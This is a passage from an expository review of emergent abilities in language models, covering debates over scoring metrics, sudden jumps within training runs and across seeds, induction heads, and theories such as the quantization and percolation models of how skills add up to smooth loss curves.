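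On the hardest questions, performance got worse as training compute increased and then recovered. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold, these trends roughly cancelled out, so average performance barely changed. The easy questions began their second rise at about the threshold, and once both groups were improving, the average rose sharply. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-bench tasks.

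One hard question asked in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer was "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 operations gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if "doesn't" were removed from the question. The same kind of distraction produced the U-shaped curves in the inverse scaling contest.

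Sorting the questions may create part of the pattern. If models become more confident as they grow but are still guessing, the questions they happened to guess right would go into the easy group, where performance would appear to improve, and those they guessed wrong would go into the hard group, where it would appear to get worse. The heat question suggests that some of the decline is real, because the models' error had an identifiable cause.

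Wu and Lo's continuous score also gave mixed results on whether the scoring method creates the jumps. Performance improved smoothly on a set of questions in Persian, which Wei and colleagues had listed among the classification tasks whose jumps partial credit could not explain. But scores on MMLU and the BIG-bench arithmetic test still rose sharply at the threshold.

Wu and Lo forecast the rise by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaging the two curves and converting the result into accuracy. This came closer to the actual scores than fitting an S-curve directly to accuracy. But they had located the threshold by eye on the full plot and chosen the type of curve for each group after seeing its shape, which someone working before the large models existed could not have done.

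### Practice with the type of question

Re-scoring cannot correct for a model's unfamiliarity with the format of a test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on the same facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing a sentence with the fact after 70,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions after 868,000. When a model appears to have learned a fact therefore depends on which format is plotted.

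Developers also differ in how much they prepare models for the kinds of tasks used to test them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) adjusted for this by giving models the same task-relevant training before comparing them. Most of the jumps largely vanished, including some that the choice of score could not explain. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. This suggests that MMLU's threshold partly marks the point at which models learn to handle such questions, even if they already have much of the required knowledge. This claim differs from Schaeffer and colleagues' because the extra training changes the models' answers, while re-scoring does not.

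### Whether the underlying probability moves smoothly

Much of the disagreement comes from using two different probabilities. The first is the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, and the second is its probability among only the options in the question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) compared the two in five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a school science test, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation of more than 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of questions. That share was only about 40 per cent for the second probability, and no higher for the Brier score.

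The link weakens because the wrong options usually become more probable with scale too. A model may learn what an answer to a science question looks like before it learns which answer is right. Xia and colleagues found smooth curves for BIG-bench by measuring only the correct options, and Du and colleagues raise the same objection to those curves. Both the correct and incorrect options became more probable throughout training, and they separated only near the end.

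The scoring argument therefore holds up well for GPT-3's arithmetic and for some, but not all, multiple-choice tasks. Even the first kind of probability does not always change smoothly. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to the critics, Jason Wei pointed to a task in which models transcribe from the phonetic alphabet. The loss on this task breaks sharply from its earlier trend. Wei also showed that some BIG-bench scores that award partial credit rise sharply at the same threshold as exact match.

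Recent work on single training runs has produced clearer cases of jumps under continuous scores. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of one correct token in small Pythia models. On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, this probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one and still found abrupt switches during training. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score. These are jumps over training steps or differences between seeds, so they do not prove that a curve against model size must jump. They do show that a continuous score does not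 always turn a jump into a smooth rise. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all.

### Whether anyone could have forecast the jump

A smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate, and exact match magnifies any error in the forecast. If a forecaster expects per-token accuracy, p, to reach 0.90 and it reaches 0.95, the forecast score for a ten-token answer is 35 per cent and the true score is 60 per cent. For a fifty-token answer, the forecast is 0.5 per cent and the true score is 8 per cent. The forecaster must also estimate p accurately from small models that almost never get a whole answer right.

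On multiple-choice questions, whether a model's answer is marked correct also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers this question correctly.

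A loss threshold is only partly useful for forecasting. Scaling laws can indicate how much compute a developer needs to reach a loss of 2.2, but under Du and colleagues' definition the score is flat at losses above the threshold, so nobody can identify 2.2 as the threshold from models that have not reached it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) treats the work on loss thresholds as support for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that abilities can be forecast. That is reasonable once the threshold for a task is known, but loss thresholds do not help forecast performance on a task that no model can yet do.

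Schaeffer and colleagues chose jumps that others had already found and showed that a different score would have made them look gradual. They did not predict a large model's exact-match score from smaller models. For forecasting, they advised using continuous scores or, failing that, much larger test sets. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further and headed part of its account of the paper "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which the experiments do not support. In 2023, Wei knew of no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, and considered the question open.

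### Whether only fully correct answers matter

Wei also argued that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would be little help in judging whether the model can add.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model's progress to an athlete's training. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they have several steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest. Barak adds that before anyone has solved a task, we may not know how to break it into steps that could be scored separately.

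For tasks like these, the jump in usefulness is real even when p rises smoothly, and re-scoring doesn't remove it. The jump follows from Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, in which p^L is the chance that every step succeeds.

But some sharp scores do not match what users want. BIG-bench also uses BLEU, which compares the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can get a BLEU score of zero, because it contains no sequence of four words to match. Readers may well value a partial improvement in a summary or translation. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether people's judgements of quality rise gradually or jump.

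## Jumps inside single training runs and across random seeds

Researchers can test checkpoints from one training run to see whether an ability appeared suddenly, and repeat the run with other random seeds to see whether the ability appears again. A benchmark curve with one finished model per size cannot show either. Model size and design stay fixed within a run, so they cannot cause a jump there. Researchers can also compare the network's internals just before and after a jump, and alter them to see whether the ability changes.

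### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a passage, by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of the increase in this measure came in one short window of training, when a circuit that repeats earlier text also formed.

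The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has recorded at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Dursley" holds a record of "Mrs". An induction head in a later layer matches the current token against these records, attends to "Dursley" and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. The circuit can also make predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at predicting "Dursley" during the window but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

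The window ran from about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 2 per cent of training for the large models. The score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, with little difference between model sizes. The change was large enough to leave a small bump in the average loss. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with it. Single-layer models, which cannot link two heads in this way, had neither the bump nor the rise in score.

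Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could match on the preceding token. One-layer models then made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. They also removed induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, and almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models, they had only correlations, sometimes from just 15 checkpoints, and removed no heads. Some broader change, such as the network learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

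Later experiments on very small networks support the causal account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), loss fell suddenly to near zero as the circuit formed. Cutting the connection between the first-layer heads and the output barely affected accuracy, so the second-layer heads were producing the answers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network so simple that 19 numbers capture its behaviour. Three of these numbers make up an induction head, and learning followed almost the same course when only those three were trained.

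A sudden change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked previous-token heads and induction heads in five sets of Pythia checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens, the strongest previous-token head scored 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the strongest induction head was still at 0.019. One stage later, the induction score had reached 0.93 and the models could copy random sequences. The ability did not always last. In the 70-million-parameter model, the induction score had fallen back to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

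### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT, a language model from Google, learns by filling in hidden words. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three seeds and measured how much of a sentence's grammatical structure they could recover from the attention weights alone.

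This measure rose sharply over a short period, at about the same point in all three runs, and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, scores rose abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair of nearly identical ones. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the average loss, between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores.

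To test whether the internal structure was necessary, the researchers added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, neither jump was clearly visible. The penalised models still scored 67 per cent on BLiMP, above the 50 per cent expected from guessing but below the 74 per cent of ordinary models. Rewarding the same attention left the BLiMP score at 74 per cent and made the loss much worse. Among ordinary runs, stronger syntactic attention was not associated with better scores either. A network may need only a certain amount of this structure before its grammar improves.

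The timing of the penalty also mattered. If Chen and colleagues lifted it after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and the model did slightly better, though the advantage faded with longer training. By about 6,000 steps, a penalised network had begun to improve using another strategy. If the penalty continued well beyond that, the network never developed the structure in a burst, even after the penalty ended. The results were worst when they lifted the penalty while the other strategy was forming. A jump can therefore depend on what the network has already learned, which can't be inferred from its size and total training data.

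Jumps in handling repetition and grammar are visible in the average loss because they affect so many tokens, but most jumps are not. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped training examples whose losses changed in similar ways and found frequent breakthroughs within groups while the overall loss curve stayed smooth.

### When some seeds succeed and others fail

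The three BERT runs jumped at about the same time. On other tasks, runs succeed with some seeds and fail with others. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The models wrote the digits in reverse order, with hints marking their positions, which makes the method easier to extend to longer numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two groups, one high and one low, with few runs in between.

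Two such groups can turn a gradual change into a jump. Suppose, for example, that a run scores 90 per cent if it learns the task and 25 per cent if it does not, and that model size affects only the chance of learning it.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.2 | 38% | 25% |
| Second | 0.4 | 51% | 25% |
| Third | 0.6 | 64% | 90% |
| Largest | 0.8 | 77% | 90% |

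The mean at the smallest size is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 90, or 38, and it rises by 13 points at each step. The median jumps by 65 points between the second and third sizes, where success becomes more likely than failure. A developer who trains one model per size sees neither the mean nor the median. There is a 54 per cent chance that the plot shows a single jump, which could fall in any of the three gaps, and a 39 per cent chance that at least one larger model scores lower than the next smaller one. Otherwise, all four models get the same score.

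The addition runs showed a similar pattern. As the networks grew wider or deeper, the most common score jumped while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20 per cent grew gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. Between two layers and three, however, a group of highly successful runs appeared suddenly. The task therefore does have a minimum network size, but it is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed, so a plot with one run per size could easily overestimate it.

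Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count, with 250 seeds at each size. When they plotted runs with the same seed number across sizes, one number gave a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line. This difference was due to chance, since sharing a seed number does not meaningfully connect networks of different sizes. With depth held fixed, the mean counting score fell as the networks grew wider and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the mean dipped because runs became less likely to succeed. Some of the U-shaped curves in language models could have the same cause, but testing this would require many runs at each size.

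The runs still fell into groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the two groups did not come from exact-match scoring. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the answers. Averaging over all the tokens would have diluted a single wrong digit.

They then tested models on MMLU. Training dozens of models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU data, most runs scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, one group of runs stayed near zero and another reached 25 per cent or more. With more than 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent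 or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run with only 10 per cent MMLU data.

A score near zero, far below guessing, means the model was not producing valid answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a run learned the answer format. This fits with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that practice with the type of question removes many jumps. The runs also shared all their lower layers, so they were less independent than separately trained models. Even so, the runs' losses on MMLU answers formed two clear groups, while their losses on training text had a single peak. A run's average loss would not be enough to tell which group it belonged to.

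In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. The wrong rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent on sentences like this, because they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, but chance still decided which rule they learned, so most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the accompanying statements in the training data were of the kind that favours the correct one.

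### Attention patterns that arrive suddenly

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared runs after training had ended. Researchers need many checkpoints from many seeds to see when an ability appears. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provided these in *PolyPythias*. They trained the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters nine more times each, making ten runs per size with 154 checkpoints per run.

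Baherwani and colleagues gave models of these five sizes short prompts with one correct next token. To predict it, a model had to copy a sequence of digits, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or name the person who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. The correct token's probability rose suddenly in run after run, but the step at which it rose varied widely between seeds. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average and failed less often. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the digits, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

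A jump during training can look like a jump across model sizes when all the models train for the same number of steps. Every Pythia run stops after 143,000 steps. If a small model needed 200,000 steps to learn a task and a larger one needed 50,000, only the larger model would have learned it by the end of its run. A plot of the finished models would then show the ability only above a certain size, even though the smaller model might have learned it with more training.

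To find what had changed inside the network, Baherwani and colleagues next ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that answered correctly and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then imposed these patterns on the preceding checkpoint one head at a time, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and ranked the heads by how much the correct token's probability rose. Imposing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, these included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied, which are the two roles in an induction circuit. The rest of the older network could evidently already use the right tokens once the heads attended to them.

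One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to demonstrate the recovery. They partly addressed this by repeating the ranking with other copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model. The sets of heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. They also found that a model could learn to answer different prompts for the same task at different times. An average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

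### Why some patterns are hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that do. In one, the model saw a row of 16 random bits and had to produce a second row. Each bit in the second row depended on whether the number of ones in three particular positions of the first row was odd or even, and the model had to learn which positions mattered. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, with the model learning one of the new bits at each step. In the step they examined closely, two attention heads began attending to the right positions at the same moment.

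How easily the model learned the task depended on the length of the row and the number of relevant positions. With rows of 8 bits, it could learn the task for any number of relevant positions. With 16, it struggled most when about half the positions mattered. With 32, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless the answer depended on a single position or on all of them. The number of possible combinations may explain much of this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8.

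The other task used rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The attention pattern is simple, and the rules stayed the same as the rows got longer. The loss fell smoothly for short rows, but for longer ones it stayed flat and then dropped, and with 512 cells per row the model had learned nothing after 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention weights towards the correct cells, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps at every length. The same kind of nudge removed the flat periods in the bit task. The obstacle in both tasks was therefore finding which tokens to attend to, and whether learning looked smooth or sudden depended on how many irrelevant tokens surrounded the relevant ones.

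More attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it early. This would explain why larger language models learn sooner and more reliably. But adding layers did not always help, as networks with 8 or 12 layers failed the bit task, which a single layer could solve.

### The order in which skills appear

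Although the timing varies from run to run, models learn skills in a fairly stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from four model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's exact-match accuracy passed 80 per cent.

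Across 45 pairs of models, the two models in a pair tended to learn tasks in a similar order, even though the model families had different training data. The rank correlation between their orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and finally tasks with several steps. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one of them, and in three it came before both.

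All three of those reversals involved finding a first letter. The task design may explain this, because the example of the simple version uses a whole sentence while the composite examples use a single word. *Simple* and *composite* describe how the researchers built the tasks, which may differ from how a network solves them.

How closely models agree on the order in which they learn tasks depends on how learning is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can reach half of its low best score early without being able to do the task. However, the main analysis tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, which would raise the agreement between two models that failed the same tasks. Models could also share an order without jumps,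 since smooth curves would cross a fixed threshold in order of difficulty too.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change over training, using the accuracy curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average across tasks, depending on the model. The average error rose in every model when they used only simple tasks for the prediction. Combining skills therefore seems to involve some learning beyond the individual skills.

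A single answer can depend on several mechanisms. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on interleaved number sequences, each marked with a label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that sequence. It learned to predict the second value after the label much earlier in training than the first, and it used separate circuits for the two. Checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar gap, with the model able to continue a translation before it could reliably start one. An exact-match score would stay low until both mechanisms were in place, then jump once.

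### Stable averages and larger models

Average benchmark scores vary much less between seeds than the scores on these selected tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss spiked suddenly. However, two models can get the same score while answering different questions correctly. Agreement between the answers of two runs with different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

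The average score also looks stable at a larger size. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures on a particular task. If one run in ten failed, all three would succeed 73 per cent of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs at 7 billion parameters, but the checkpoints are not public.

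The detailed evidence about what changes during a jump comes from still smaller models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts and models of at most 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether their results extend to more sophisticated abilities. The positions to find in their artificial tasks were also fixed, whereas an induction head must find a different position in every text.

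Any of these jumps could have been gradual between one checkpoint and the next. Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart after the first thousand steps. Liu and colleagues sampled about every 20 billion tokens, an interval several times longer than induction heads can take to form.

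## How many sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve

The jumps during training came at different steps for different tasks. If a model makes thousands of such gains, and each affects only a few tokens, the average loss can fall smoothly even though no single ability improves smoothly. Several theories formalize this idea, but they differ on whether a model learns a skill all at once, what determines the order of learning, and how skills combine.

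### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units. They call these units quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. One unit might retrieve a fact, and another might carry out a method such as addition. The model makes three assumptions:

- A network has either learned a skill or not, and its loss depends only on which skills it has learned.
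- It learns skills in order of usefulness, starting with the ones it needs most often.
- If skills are ranked by how often predictions need them, the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^-(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

Suppose that every prediction needs exactly one skill, and that a missing skill adds 1 to the loss on that prediction. The share of predictions that need skill k is p_k = k^-(a+1)/Z, where Z is the sum of k^-(a+1) over all k, so that the shares add up to 1. Once the network has learned the first n skills, its loss above the unavoidable minimum E is the combined share of the skills it still lacks:

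L − E = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …

The area under the curve x^-(a+1) from n to infinity approximates the sum of the terms k^-(a+1) for k above n. That area is n^-a/a, which gives

L − E ≈ n^-a/(aZ)

For a = 1, Z is π²/6, or 1.645, and the excess loss is about 0.608/n.

| Skills learned (n) | Excess loss, approximate | Excess loss, exact sum | Part of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
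| 10 | 0.0608 | 0.0579 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00608 | 0.00605 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.000608 | 0.000608 | 0.1% |

Each new skill lowers the loss abruptly, but the nth skill lowers it by only about a/n of what remains. By the thousandth skill, the steps are too small to see on a loss curve.

To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill uses the same number of parameters. The number of skills a network can learn then grows in proportion to its number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^-a. For data, they assume the network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill. A dataset of size D contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the number of skills the network can learn from it grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(-a/(a+1)). Loss should therefore fall more slowly with data than with parameters.

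Language models don't clearly follow this rule. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. For a = 0.34, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, and Michaud and colleagues noted that 0.28 was slightly closer to this than to 0.34. In the corrected law, the exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, but the model predicts only 0.26 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the corrected law.

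### A task with 500 known skills

Michaud and colleagues built a task that matches their assumptions. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular random bits is odd or even. They set a to 0.4, so the frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^-1.4, and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

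The average loss fell roughly as a power law with network size, data and training steps. On individual subtasks, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned common subtasks before rare ones. The model's predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. A subtask that was ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn.

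This shows that sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve in a task designed to have separate skills. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result mathematically in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They analysed a two-layer network learning to imitate another network with many neurons. It learns each of those neurons abruptly, at a time that can be calculated, yet the total error follows a smooth scaling law. The sudden learning follows from the training rule and does not have to be assumed.

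### The search for skills in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of real text. If predicting each token depended on one skill, its loss should drop once as models get larger. Some tokens behaved this way, but most improved at several model sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run per model size.

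They then tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient for each one, which is the direction in which training on that token would push the model's parameters. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. In one group, each token was the next item in a numbered sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, though usually in contexts that had something else in common.

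If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the assumed power law. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08 when group size is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the parity task, where the true slope is −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The exponent of 0.083, like Kaplan's, describes the total loss. The corrected law, which subtracts E, has an exponent of 0.348 and would imply a slope of −1.35. The measured slope is compatible with both values, so it supports the theory only weakly.

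### Abilities that need several parts

The quantization model treats skills as independent. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied abilities that need several skills at once. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images showed only large red circles and the three kinds of shape that differ from them in exactly one property. The researchers then asked the model to draw the four combinations missing from its training images.

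The model learned to draw combinations one change away from the training images around the 20th pass through the data. Small blue triangles, two changes away, appeared suddenly around the 40th. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. The product stayed low until the model learned to change colour, the last of the three skills it needed. An average of the three probabilities rose much more smoothly. Multiplying probabilities across skills is similar to multiplying them across tokens, which gives p^L for an answer of L tokens that are each right with probability p.

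They also give a formula for timing. If a model has probability q of learning each part at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all m parts by step t is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^m

With q at 1 per cent, this gives:

| Parts needed (m) | Step at 10% chance | Step at 50% chance | Step at 90% chance | 90% step divided by 10% step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 22 |
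| 3 | 62 | 157 | 335 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 1.8 |

An ability that needs more parts takes longer to appear, but the delay grows only logarithmically, so an ability with 100 parts takes about seven times as long as one with a single part. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent also takes longer, about 300 steps with ten parts compared with about 220 with one. It still looks sharper with more parts because it follows a longer flat period, especially on the logarithmic axis that researchers usually use to plot model size and compute.

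To predict when a jump will happen with this formula, a forecaster would need to know every part and how fast the model learns it. Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, varying gender, smile and hair colour. The model mostly learned the combinations in the same order, but it learned one new combination before it had mastered the training ones. They caution against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

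### Combinations of skills in text

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) derive from the scaling law when models learn to combine skills. They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a large set. For example, to work out who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of politics. Arora and Goyal also assume that a model's mistakes on questions about such passages track its loss above E.

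They then prove that if the excess loss halves, the model becomes at least as good at pairs of skills as it previously was at single skills. In Hoffmann's law, the excess roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold. Another tenfold increase in both would make the model as good at combinations of four. With 10,000 skills there are about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion combinations of four, so training text could not contain examples of them all. If the theory is right, a large model must be able to combine skills it has never seen together.

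Competence in this theory is a success rate between 0 and 1, so a model can be partly competent at a skill. Arora and Goyal expect gradual gains on most tasks, which they call "slow emergence". Their theory gives a minimum rate of improvement, averaged over many combinations of skills. It cannot predict when a particular ability will appear, because it does not predict how quickly loss falls on a given type of text, such as mathematics. The proof also depends on assumptions about how text is made, and nobody can check those assumptions without a list of the skills.

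### When enough concepts are linked

Percolation theory describes how scattered links suddenly join into one large network. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to what a model can infer about things and their properties. Suppose a model has read that men walk, that men can be tall and that a lawyer is tall. It might then infer that lawyers walk, without having read it. With few links, the concepts form many small clusters and few such inferences are possible. Past a threshold, most concepts are in a single cluster.

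If E things and K properties are linked at random (E no longer stands for loss), the threshold is about √(E × K) links. For 90 things and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Past the threshold, the largest cluster grows steadily from zero, so the theory predicts that improvement starts suddenly, not that performance instantly becomes high.

Lubana and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and ten classes that determined which properties could go with which things. A small transformer learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved at putting scrambled sentences in order. Much later, it began to pair things correctly with descriptive properties. Its score on these pairings eventually reached 30 to 35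 per cent, compared with the maximum of about 20 per cent it could have reached using memorised pairs.

The theory predicts that this last improvement will begin after a number of steps proportional to √K, so four times as many properties should double the wait. The model's use of descriptive properties followed this rule. But its ability to unscramble descriptive sentences followed K^1.5, so four times as many properties made the wait eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things. So after measuring a transition in one run, they can predict how its timing will change in another, but they can't yet predict when a task that relies on it will improve. They left real language models to future work.

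### What determines the order

In the quantization model, frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds difficulty, which depends on what the network already knows. For example, x^8 is much easier to learn for a network that can already square numbers, because it can compute x^8 by squaring three times. In this theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency.

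They tested this on parity tasks, some of which built on the answers to others. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the composite tasks were about as common as the tasks they built on. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, and learned them directly. A network can therefore learn the same skills in a different order if the training data changes. This might explain some of the cases in which Liu and colleagues saw a language model master a composite task before one of its parts.

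Yet the order was fairly stable in their language models. Two of these, Amber and Crystal, had a rank correlation of 0.87 between their learning orders, even though Amber was trained mostly on ordinary text and Crystal on data with a large share of code. Either the tested skills are about equally common in both datasets, or difficulty matters more than frequency. Nobody has measured the frequencies, so the result does not settle which theory is right.

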